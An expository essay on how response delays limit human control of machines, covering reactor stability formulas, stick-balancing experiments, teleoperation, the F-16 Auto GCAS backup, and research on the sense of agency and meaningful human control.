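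The limit of 1.44 doubling times also applies only when the correction is proportional to a single delayed measurement. *Effects of Roots of Maximal Multiplicity on the Stability of Some Classes* (2020) describes a scheme that combines two delayed measurements, which also reflect earlier corrections. This scheme can work as long as *aτ* is less than 2, which raises the limit for the reactor to 173 seconds.

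### What prediction buys

An operator who understands the reactor can respond to the temperature he expects at the moment when his correction takes effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues use a predictor of this kind. For the reactor, the calculation is:

predicted error = latest error × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) + effect of corrections already on their way

Suppose the latest reading is 1 degree too hot and the delay is two minutes, well beyond the 87-second limit. Without correction, the error would be 4 degrees by the time new cooling took effect. If the operator has already ordered cooling that will remove 3 of those degrees, he needs to order only enough to remove 1 more. The man in the shower could have used the same method by allowing for the hot water already in the pipe.

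A perfect prediction cancels the delay, so an operator with a perfect model could stabilise the reactor however long the delay was. But people cannot predict perfectly, because their senses, internal models and movements are all imprecise (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023, *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*).

Prediction also gives no help against a disturbance that nobody foresaw. If a valve sticks and suddenly heats the reactor by 1 degree, no correction for it can arrive until the full delay has passed. By then the error has grown by a factor of

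2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If an error in a reactor's temperature doubles every minute, an error of 1 degree grows to 2.7 degrees after a delay of 87 seconds, and to 32 degrees after five minutes. After ten minutes it would reach 1,024 degrees, but the reactor would be destroyed before then.

Small measurement errors grow by the same factor. Leong and Doyle (2016) proved in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that, for an unstable process with a delay, a control loop's worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least 2^(delay ÷ doubling time), whatever controller the designer chooses. With a five-minute delay, a thermometer whose reading wavers by 0.1 degrees at the worst possible frequency will make the reactor's temperature waver by at least 3.2 degrees. A designer can make the loop less sensitive at that frequency, but only by making it more sensitive at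 others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of the bed makes the other side rise.

A slow supervisor with a good model of the process can therefore manage routine growth. The supervisor still needs accurate instruments and a process that can withstand an unexpected disturbance that grows during the delay.

### Balancing a stick

Anyone can try out these limits by balancing a stick on a fingertip. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest stick that a person can balance by responding, after a delay, to its angle and to how fast that angle is changing:

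shortest length = ¾*gτ*²

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A person with a delay of 0.2 seconds could balance a stick as short as 0.75 × 9.81 × 0.2² ≈ 0.29 metres. The formula squares the delay, so someone with twice the delay would need a stick four times as long.

The lean of a 0.29-metre stick doubles about every 0.098 seconds, so the longest workable delay is about two doubling times. This is longer than the reactor's 1.44 because the person combines two measurements, angle and speed, instead of using one.

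Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula by having 27 novices balance simulated sticks on a screen with a computer mouse. The novices' own delay averaged 0.27 seconds, the equipment added 0.12, and the researchers added up to another 0.3. A novice succeeded with a stick of a given length by keeping it within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. For 21 of the 27, the length of the shortest stick they could balance was nearly proportional to the square of the delay, as the formula predicts.

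But all 27 participants needed longer sticks than the formula gives. The theoretical minimum for an average participant was about 1.1 metres with no added delay and about 3.5 metres with the full 0.3 seconds. The formula assumes that people correct with exactly the right strength, and small errors make a large difference. The researchers calculated that, at a delay of about 0.3 seconds, allowing for a 10 per cent error in the response to the stick's angle raises the minimum length from about 0.7 metres to about 1.7. To balance the 0.7-metre stick with that margin for error, a person would have to react in about two thirds of the time. A supervisor who plans to work at the theoretical limit will probably fail too, because their corrections won't be exactly right.

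Experts can balance sticks shorter than the formula's minimum. In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (Milton, Meyer and colleagues, 2016), seated experts had a delay of 0.23 seconds, which gives a minimum of 0.39 metres. The shortest stick they could balance for four minutes was 0.32 metres long. Milton and colleagues explained this with a model in which the experts predict how the stick will move. Other explanations are possible, since the formula covers only responses to angle and speed. In *Sensory uncertainty and stick balancing at the fingertip* (2014), Insperger and Milton calculated the shortest stick under five strategies, including one that also uses the stick's acceleration.

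People may not predict when they don't need to. Nagy and colleagues had 31 people balance a stick by moving a cart along a straight track, which made the stick's lean easier to see than when balancing it on a fingertip. Six had practised for many days and the others for only one, but a model without prediction fitted both groups better than one with it. The researchers concluded that prediction is unnecessary when people can see enough. However, the stick was 90 centimetres long, more than twice the theoretical minimum for the participants' delay, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would do with a stick closer to that minimum.

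How well a person controls something depends on what he can see as well as how quickly he responds. In Nagy and Insperger (2023), *The Critical Length is a Good Measure to Distinguish between Stick Balancing*, the shortest stick people could balance was about half as long when it fell from side to side as when it fell towards or away from them, because people are worse at judging depth. Leong and Doyle found that looking at a low point on the stick, with the tip out of sight, makes balancing harder than using a shorter stick does. An operator watching the wrong gauge may therefore gain more from a better gauge than from faster reactions.

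### Too many processes at once

A supervisor who responds instantly can still have too much to supervise. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilise an unstable process. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the usual version, in which this minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors of all the unstable modes. Each unstable mode is an independent way in which errors can grow, and a simple process like the reactor has only one. With logarithms to base 2, the controller needs more than one bit per doubling time for each mode whose errors grow steadily.

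To see why, suppose the operator knows only that the reactor's temperature is within 1 degree of some estimate. He can allow for the estimated error, but his uncertainty doubles over one doubling time, so the temperature could then be anywhere within 2 degrees of his new estimate. With one bit of information, he can learn whether it is in the upper or lower half of that range, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 degree either way. If he gets less than one bit per doubling time, the uncertainty grows without limit, and he can't correct an error when he doesn't know its size or direction. Exactly one bit per doubling time only keeps the uncertainty constant, so he needs slightly more to bring the temperature under control.

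This is the minimum under ideal conditions. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that the controller needs at least this much information when there are unknown disturbances or communication delays. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the theory to processes whose behaviour isn't known exactly.

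The requirements of separate processes add up. As *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* puts it in the case of a noisy channel, each unstable mode needs the channel to carry its own stream of messages. Suppose one person supervises 600 independent reactors whose errors all double every minute. Each needs more than one bit a minute, so together they need more than

600 ÷ 60 = 10 bits per second

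That would use up the roughly 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated people can process. Ten reactors would do the same if their errors doubled every second, as would 36,000 if the errors doubled every hour. Real supervisors would reach their limit with far fewer reactors, because the theorem assumes that every bit describes the errors as efficiently as possible. Alarms and dashboards are less efficient than that, and a person must also use some capacity to choose and make the corrections.

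This example depends on the reactors being independent. If all 600 shared one cooling system and always had the same temperature, one reading would describe them all and one correction would fix them all, so together they would need only a little more than one bit a minute.

The supervisor's delay and the number of processes are therefore separate limits, and fixing one may not fix the other. Ten people could divide the 600 reactors so that each needed to process only about 1 bit per second. But if each person took two minutes to respond, none could stabilise even one reactor by proportional correction. Faster instruments could cut the delay to ten seconds, but one person in charge of all 600 reactors would still have too much information to process.

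### Where the equations stop applying

These equations describe steering a process, but a supervisor can often stop it instead. An operator with a ten-minute delay can't correct an error that doubles every minute, but can still shut the reactor down if it is intact by then. Shutdown stops the reaction that makes the error grow, so the operator no longer has to keep up with it.

A control loop can also be stable in theory but fail in practice. An operator with an 80-second delay is within the 87-second limit for stability, but a sudden error will grow to two and a half times its original size before any correction arrives, so a reactor that can tolerate only a doubling will fail.

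The equations also assume that errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, which is usually a good approximation only near the target. A computer worm that doubles every minute spreads more slowly once few uninfected machines are left, while a queue of customers may grow steadily until the software handling it crashes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that in linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, similar methods can keep a process near a target and bring it back from far away. In nonlinear systems these are fundamentally different problems. An engineer who keeps a network stable every day may therefore be unable to restore it after a collapse, even if he responds just as quickly.

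Institutions fit the equations less well than reactors do. Leong and Doyle warn that treating all delays as one is an idealisation, because large systems have many parts with different communication delays. In a software company, a monitoring program may detect a fault within seconds, while an engineer takes minutes to understand it and a manager takes a day to approve the repair. Organisations also seldom correct in proportion to the error. A committee may do nothing about a small problem, then replace the whole system when complaints pass some threshold. The stick-balancing models of Nagy and colleagues include such thresholds, below which people don't respond, but the researchers had to simulate these models numerically instead of using a simple formula.

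Applying the 1.44 rule to software or an institution requires identifying an error that grows in proportion to its size and measuring how fast it doubles. The number of customers affected by a spreading outage might grow this way for the first hour. If it doubles every ten minutes and engineers correct it in proportion to the latest count, their response must take effect within about 14 minutes of a change in that count. Public trust in a government probably doesn't qualify, because nobody knows whether it declines at a steady rate or how large a correction would restore it.

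## When does a shorter delay give people more control?

An operator who waits a minute for a thermometer to update loses as much time as one who takes a minute longer to think, and the thermometer is usually easier to improve. Delays like this are the best argument against blaming fast machines for the loss of human control, because in these cases people lose control when the machine responds too slowly.

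### Licklider's battle

Licklider (1960) made the case for shorter delays in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March, two months before Wiener's warning appeared in *Science*. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle with the help of a computer of the day. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. By the time the commander receives 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, which only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation, the battle is long over.

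The computer works for less than six minutes of that week, so a machine a thousand times faster would have saved the commander less than six minutes. Nearly all the delay comes from writing the program and waiting for a turn. Licklider thought large computers were already too fast and too expensive to work with one person at a time, and he wanted many users to share each one. He was asking for shorter interface latency rather than shorter machine loop time.

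In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed several hours of calculation to put six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but he noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on how much clerical work it would take. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who needs a morning to check one figure will probably not check many.

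Licklider complained that people using the computers of 1960 had to foresee every alternative before the program ran. He wanted them to be able to look at a partial result and change direction. Wiener wanted the same thing when he wrote that the feedback should go through us, but he was worried about a machine that keeps acting while its owner thinks. Licklider's computer answers a question and then waits for the next one, so its speed doesn't reduce the user's control.

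A quick answer is more useful when the person has less time to decide. Licklider expected a company president to want to work directly with a computer only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. A military commander, he thought, could not safely count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. Suppose the commander has three questions, each depending on the previous answer. If the computer takes three minutes to answer each question, he has one minute left to think. If it takes three seconds, he has nearly all ten minutes.

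### How quick is quick enough?

Once people could work with a computer directly, engineers argued about how fast it had to answer. Miller (1968), an IBM researcher, thought in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* that they could not settle the argument because they had not asked "Response time to what?" He listed the different things people do at a terminal and gave each its own limit. He recommended answers in about 2 seconds within a task. Between tasks, people could wait up to about 15 seconds, and if an answer would take longer, they should be free to do something else in the meantime.

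Designers have repeated these numbers ever since, but they were Miller's professional judgement, not measurements. *On the Psychological Importance of Time in a Time Sharing System*, published the same year, also called for different response times for different operations. It assumed that people value a quick response mainly because they value their own time. If that were the only reason, a slow computer would waste people's time but not make their decisions worse.

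Later experiments suggest that delay also makes people examine less, even when it is too short to affect their schedule. In 2014 the computer scientists Zhicheng Liu and Jeffrey Heer had people explore large sets of data on a screen, and added half a second to the computer's response in some sessions. With the extra delay, people did less, looked at less of the data, and made observations and formed hypotheses at a lower rate. Those who began with the slower version also did worse after the delay was removed. The participants weren't supervising a process that could get out of control while they looked, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone would supervise a power station.

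Longer waits also add to intervention time when supervisors turn to other work while the computer is busy. They then have to notice the reply, put the other work down and remember what the question was. Measuring only the computer's response time would miss this delay.

### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, engineers who hoped to operate machinery in space from the ground faced a delay they could not remove. A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon, and the round trip through a relay satellite takes 5 to 6 seconds, according to *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970). An operator on Earth who moves a mechanical hand on the Moon sees the result only after the round trip.

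In some of the first experiments, people had to follow a target that kept moving. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), the target's motion combined four waves, the fastest of which repeated 16 times a minute. One cycle of that wave lasts 3.75 seconds, so a person who copied it 1.9 seconds late would always be moving in the wrong direction.

Handling objects is easier because most of them stay where they are. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this with a simple mechanical hand that could move in two directions and grasp. They had people pick up a small block with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that in this work and in more complex tasks, most operators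 spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement, stopped until they could see where it had taken the hand, and then made another, rather than moving continuously and correcting themselves as the late pictures came in.

This made their times predictable from how they performed without any delay. In simplified form:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

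Suppose that a task takes 10 seconds without delay and the operator has to stop and look eight times. If the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds, the task will take about 10 + 8 × (0.2 + 3.2) = 37 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds, and about a minute with a delay of 6 seconds. More precise work requires more stops, because a hand that has to finish within a millimetre of its target needs more corrections than one that can miss by a centimetre.

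Black repeated the experiment with a better machine, an arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and wrist in every direction. He delayed the television picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video recorder and running the tape through a second one further along. Three students each stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They completed 360 trials in total, some with the delay and some without.

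The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay. All of the students moved and waited, although nobody had told them about earlier research or suggested a technique. They lost most time on the final positioning. When they fitted the plate over the peg without a delay, a tighter hole made no clear difference to their times, but with the delay it slowed them significantly. They also had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds after each movement, which was difficult because even breathing could shift it.

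As in the shower, moving and waiting works only because nothing gets worse during the wait. The operator still decides on every movement, but he makes each one without seeing its effect and can correct it only after it is over.

### Giving the remote machine more to do

If the operator can't respond in time, the remote machine can make some of the responses itself. McCandlish (1967) tried this in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, using an early computer with a screen. Participants turned knobs to make a pair of simulated fingers pick up a block and put it in a hole. The three participants, including McCandlish, averaged 72 to 91 seconds without a delay and 230 to 287 seconds with a delay of 12.8 seconds.

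Two of them then tried the task with three automatic routines. The first grasped and lifted the block, the second searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block and let go. The operator decided when to start each routine and could switch it off, but the knobs had no effect while it ran. The table gives each participant's average time, with the average number of commands in brackets.

| Condition | First participant | Second participant |
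|---|---|---|
| No delay, by hand | 90 seconds (20) | 91 seconds (22) |
| No delay, all three routines | 140 seconds (19) | 129 seconds (17) |
| 12.8-second delay, by hand | 210 seconds (30) | 230 seconds (24) |
| 12.8-second delay, all three routines | 207 seconds (21) | 286 seconds (16) |

With the long delay, both participants needed about a third fewer commands when they used the routines, and both said the task was much easier. But the first was no faster than by hand, although he had averaged 260 seconds by hand in an earlier round, and the second was slower. McCandlish noticed that the participants still waited to see whether each step had worked. They also wanted an occasional picture while a routine was running to reassure themselves that it was doing the right thing. Without a delay, the task took about 50% longer with the routines, which irritated both participants.

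McCandlish's study is weak evidence because it used only two people, a simulated block and crude routines. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, later built a system in which novices could write whole programs of movements for a remote arm, and reported an advantage with and without a 3-second delay. McCandlish's results still show why delay encouraged engineers to automate. People did better by hand when they could see and act at once, and gained from leaving the details to automatic routines only when the delay made those details exhausting.

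Ferrell and Sheridan described this arrangement in IEEE Spectrum (1967) as supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits, and a machine closes the fast control loop. Sheridan later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a history of the field, that the supervisor also gives the machine plans, assumptions and instructions for what to do if something goes wrong. The machine does the task using its own sensors, then reports what it has achieved and any difficulties it had.

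A remote machine that reacts to its own sensors can respond to events that would be over before the supervisor heard of them. If a mechanical hand on the Moon drops a tool from a height of one metre, the tool hits the ground in about 1.1 seconds, before an image of the slip reaches Earth. A sensor in the hand could detect the slip and tighten the grip within a fraction of a second. Sheridan added that supervisory control can help even without a transmission delay, if preventing a collision or a drop requires faster reactions than a person has.

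This means the operator gives up control of the fingers and can no longer decide how hard to grip or which way to turn the block. An order to stop arrives as late as any other order. The delay between person and machine reduced direct human control in this case, and making the remote machine respond more slowly would not have restored any of it.

Engineers could keep more of the direct control, without shortening the signal delay, by showing the operator a prediction of the machine's movement. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested such a display with 30 people who drove a vehicle along a course at up to 5 miles an hour with a delay of 2.6 seconds. At top speed, the vehicle covers nearly 6 metres before a command takes effect. For a mechanical arm, Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, describes a stick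 figure, drawn over the delayed television picture, that moves as soon as the operator moves the control. The operator can then make several movements before stopping to check them against the real picture. The prediction is only as good as the computer's model of the arm, and it can't show an obstacle that the model leaves out. Sheridan's paper reviews 30 years of this research and covers both approaches, which designers can combine.

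### The fast backup

A quick machine can also give a person more time by waiting for him to act first. The driver heading for the wall at 20 metres per second had 1.07 seconds before the brakes had to grip. Suppose that the car has an automatic braking system that needs 0.2 seconds to decide and apply the brakes. It can leave the driver alone for 0.87 seconds and still stop the car if he does nothing. A slower system that needs 0.8 seconds would have to start after only 0.27, when hardly any driver could have reacted. In general:

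time left for the person = time available − time the backup needs

A shorter machine loop time therefore gives the person more control, provided that the designer uses the time saved to let the machine act later. The slower backup also has to act while the danger is still uncertain, so it will often brake when the driver was about to. Drivers who find this annoying may switch it off, which removes its protection.

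The calculation assumes that the system detects the wall as soon as the driver can and measures the distance correctly. A real system needs some margin for error, which shortens the driver's 0.87 seconds by the same amount. Better sensors can therefore leave him more time even if the computer is no faster.

### Auto GCAS

The United States Air Force has used a backup of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in its F-16 fighters since 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have lost consciousness in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain. An alarm can't help an unconscious pilot, and it helps the others only if they react in time, but Auto GCAS can fly the aircraft itself.

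While the pilot flies, the system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and does nothing until the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground. It then carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

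The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a system that pulled them up halfway through an attack could put them in danger. Pilots would also soon switch it off. The designers therefore counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it came while a pilot could still reasonably have been planning his own. The system has to wait until an alert pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so, and it can wait that long only because it needs almost no time to react.

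In 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The student didn't respond, and the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Any such count depends on investigators judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt of that for the unconscious student, but it is harder to establish for a pilot who was already starting to pull up.

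Auto GCAS took no decision away from the student, who was unable to make one. A conscious pilot still makes all the ordinary choices, such as where to go, how low to fly and whether to attack. The system only stops him from hitting the ground, and he can override it. This is close to the division of labour that Licklider proposed, in which people set the goals and judge the results while machines do the routine work quickly. But Licklider expected people to handle very unlikely situations, whereas Auto GCAS handles a rare emergency itself, because the designers could describe the emergency exactly and the pilot may be unable to respond.

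### Where a backup stops helping

The designers of Auto GCAS could define the harm in advance, and pilots agree with the definition. Even so, the rule against approaching the ground has an exception for landing.

Automatic braking is a less clear-cut case, because it can intervene before the driver needs to act. Suppose a driver travelling at 20 metres per second means to steer round a parked car. To stop in time, he must brake at least 28.6 metres away. If he needs to move 2 metres sideways and the tyres can accelerate his car sideways at 5 metres per second squared, the manoeuvre takes about 0.9 seconds, in which his car travels 18 metres. He can safely start steering about 10 metres after the last point at which he could brake in time, so a backup timed only by braking distance will brake half a second before he has to do anything. The backup can avoid this by waiting until the last point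 at which braking or steering could still prevent a collision, but then it must be able to steer and to detect whether the next lane is empty.

The last safe moment therefore depends on what the person is trying to do and which risks are acceptable, and even a faster computer can't work these out from speed and distance alone. Most people want to avoid hitting a wall, but they may disagree about which outcome a machine should prevent when it manages a hospital's beds or a company's investments. A backup that steps in at the last moment then enforces the choice of whoever wrote its rules. Wiener's objection that failsafe devices do little against unrecognised dangers also applies here.

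Designers can also use a quick backup to justify going faster. At 25 metres per second, the brakes must grip within 0.21 seconds for the car to stop before the wall. A backup that needs 0.2 seconds can still stop it, so the faster car may look just as safe in a crash test. But the driver now has about a hundredth of a second to act before the backup must start, down from 0.87 seconds, so the backup does all the emergency braking.

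## Does a near-instant machine take agency away from its user?

A driver who stamps on the brake a moment after an automatic system has applied it may well believe that he stopped the car. He has a sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action and its effects, although the system caused this one. People seldom notice the difference between feeling that they caused something and actually causing it, because the feeling is usually accurate. The feeling also matters for oversight. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* connects the sense of agency with feelings of responsibility and regret, and mentions a proposal that losing it is one reason operators fail to retake control when automated equipment breaks down.

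### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they feel that they did something. But people may report what they know instead of what they feel. For example, someone who has just watched an autopilot choose a course is unlikely to claim to have chosen it.

Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a key on purpose and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they judge the interval to be shorter than it was. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and two colleagues found that when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were. Many psychologists have since treated a shortened interval as a sign that people feel they produced the effect.

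Others doubt that intention does much to shorten the perceived interval. People may judge two events to be closer together in time whenever they believe that one caused the other. In 2012 the psychologist Marc Buehner reported that the interval between a keypress and a tone seemed shorter even when a machine pressed the key and people only watched. If he is right, a short estimate may show only that people think the keypress caused the tone.

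### Slow machines and automatic machines

On either measure, a late response generally weakens the feeling. In 2005 the psychologists Atsushi Sato and Asako Yasuda had people press buttons that produced tones, and the longer a tone was delayed, the less people felt that they had produced it. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) mentions many similar results with sights, sounds and touch. In one experiment it cites, people were more sensitive to a delay in the sound that their movement produced than to a delay in the movement itself. Shortening interface latency should therefore make users feel more in charge.

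Automation has the opposite effect. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The researchers automated these steps one at a time:

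| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press or, if the system had acted by itself, after a light and a sound. Participants estimated this delay on each of the nine trials per level, and after each level they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

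With each increase in automation, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer. In three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button and then waited for the same message, so the difference must have come from what they had done beforehand. People who had chosen the heading felt more responsible than people who had only approved it. This fits an experiment described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one.

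The ratings and the estimates agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84, but each person's correlation came from only four points. The estimates may also reflect how busy participants were rather than their sense of agency, since busy people tend to underestimate how much time has passed and participants had more to do at the lower levels. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, concludes that automation weakened both people's perception of the link between an action and its effect and their sense of having acted, so Buehner's explanation remains possible.

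At the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs within a certain range of delays, which depends on the task. Across the three delays, people felt less in charge when the system did more of the work. The study can't show whether a quicker response made them feel more or less in charge, because it mixed all three delays within each level and asked for only one rating at the end.

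### Moving a finger before its owner does

A quicker machine could also act before the person does. Kasahara and colleagues did this with electrical muscle stimulation, in which a small current through the skin makes a muscle contract. They attached electrodes to people's forearms so that the current bent the ring finger, making it tap a screen.

Twelve people each did 50 trials, tapping a target as soon as it appeared. The stimulator fired at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. After each tap, participants gave a score from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). When the stimulator fired within 10 milliseconds of the target's appearance, the average score was 1.25. When it fired about 300 milliseconds after the target appeared, the average was 6.81, but by then the stimulation no longer made the tap faster.

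Between these extremes, people kept some of the feeling while gaining some speed. Their scores averaged 5.13 for taps up to 80 milliseconds faster than their usual reaction time, but only 1.89 at around 160 milliseconds faster. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve:

felt agency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (*g* − 77.6)))

Here *g* is the number of milliseconds gained. The curve gives 0.79 with no gain, 0.49 with a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 with a gain of 160. The researchers recommended 80 milliseconds as the best compromise between speed and agency, but the curve falls gradually through that point, and someone whose finger moves 80 milliseconds early will, on average, feel only about half in charge.

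In a second study, 12 new participants received the stimulation 160 milliseconds after the target appeared, which the researchers expected to produce the 80-millisecond gain. These participants were quicker to begin with, so the real gain was probably closer to 50 milliseconds. They felt significantly more agency than when the stimulator fired as soon as the target appeared, but less than when they tapped by themselves.

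The researchers also had participants relax, with no intention of tapping, and let the stimulator do the tapping with the same current at the same 160 milliseconds. The score was then 1.1, almost the lowest possible. People seem to credit themselves with a movement if they meant to make it and it comes at about the moment they expected. After the first study, one participant reported not having noticed the stimulator during the taps that scored 7.

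A fast machine can therefore take over an act and leave much of the feeling of agency intact, as long as it does what the person was about to do and acts only slightly early. A designer who checks for human control by asking users whether they feel in control could approve a system that those users cannot stop. But these experiments involved finger movements and fractions of a second, so they don't show whether the same happens with decisions that take minutes.

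### When the person wants something else

Participants in these studies could only tap, whereas Tajima and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Touch is This?*, gave 15 people a choice. The screen showed the words "red" and "blue", each printed in the other colour, and people were instructed to respond to either the word or its colour. They answered with the left or right hand. Without help, they took about half a second and were right 77 per cent of the time. The stimulator then moved one of their hands towards either the right or the wrong answer, between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the words appeared.

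When the participant and the stimulator touched the same side, participants felt more responsible for right answers than for wrong ones, even when the timing was the same. When they touched different sides, the feeling depended on which touch came first. But the researchers counted every trial with touches on only one side as agreement. If the stimulator moved someone's hand before they had decided, and they then did nothing, the researchers would have counted that as agreement too. Some participants may therefore have taken credit for choices they never made, which would be worse for oversight than exaggerating their part in a joint success.

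*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a person decides not to act. Twelve people had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. A timed device stimulated the finger muscle on every trial, on average 179 milliseconds after the light. A muscle-triggered device stimulated the same muscle only after detecting the electrical activity that precedes a movement, with a delay of about 0.3 milliseconds. This stimulation speeds up the movement because a muscle contracts more quickly when stimulated than under a person's own control.

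| Result | Timed device | Muscle-triggered device |
|---|---|---|
| Felt agency on green, out of 7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Felt agency on red, out of 7 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct trials | 50% | 89% |
| Average reaction to green | 232 milliseconds | 242 milliseconds |

People took 258 milliseconds to respond in practice trials without stimulation, so both devices made them faster. The timed device also moved their fingers on red, and they could rarely resist it. Three participants said they had lost interest in the task as a result, and one of them had stopped paying attention. The muscle-triggered device also responded almost instantly, but people mostly kept both the choice and the feeling of agency because their own decision set it off.

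People sometimes tense a muscle and then change their minds before anything moves. The muscle-triggered device still removes this last chance to stop if it completes every movement as soon as the muscle tenses.

### Guiding without intervening

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes the things people do from those that merely happen to them. He thought that a movement counts as something a person does only if the person guides it while it happens. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, for example, but a mechanism in the body guides that movement, and the person does not.

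Guiding does not require constant activity. Frankfurt imagined a driver coasting downhill who is so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

By this standard, people did not guide the movements that the timed device produced. On red they wanted to keep still and could not. On green they were content to tap, but they could hardly have stopped the device if they had changed their minds. To guide his car, Frankfurt's driver must be able to intervene as well as be content with how it is moving. If his brakes fail at the top of the hill without his noticing, he feels as much in charge as before but has lost much of his control.

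A user who has no time to intervene in a machine's next action cannot stop it, but has not necessarily lost control of the machine altogether. Every driver is in this position for the next moment. A driver who needs one second to intervene and is travelling at 20 metres per second can do nothing about the next 20 metres, but he still controls the car because he guides it over periods longer than one second.

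If a machine finishes a task in a hundredth of a second, its user cannot guide the task while it runs. The user can still guide a series of a hundred such tasks if he can look at each result before starting the next. If all hundred run without a pause and nobody can reverse them, he cannot guide them after he presses start.

An action can still be the user's own if he controlled it only before it began. A darts player cannot guide the dart after letting go, but the throw is his own act because he chose where to aim and no further choices follow. A machine may make many more choices after its user has given up control, and whether those are in any sense his depends on how they relate to what he wanted.

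A person who can only stop a machine has much less influence than Frankfurt's driver, who can also steer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* calls this limited role "trivial monitoring", and its example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. A different planner might ask when he is travelling, what he is bringing and whether anyone is coming with him, and then suggest the train. His answers shape the result, and quick replies from the planner make it practical to ask so many questions.

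### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account of control that does not depend on intervening in time, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, but they intended their account to cover cars and other systems too. It builds on the argument of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot make himself go outside, does not meet the first condition.

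Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these ideas into two conditions for machines:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

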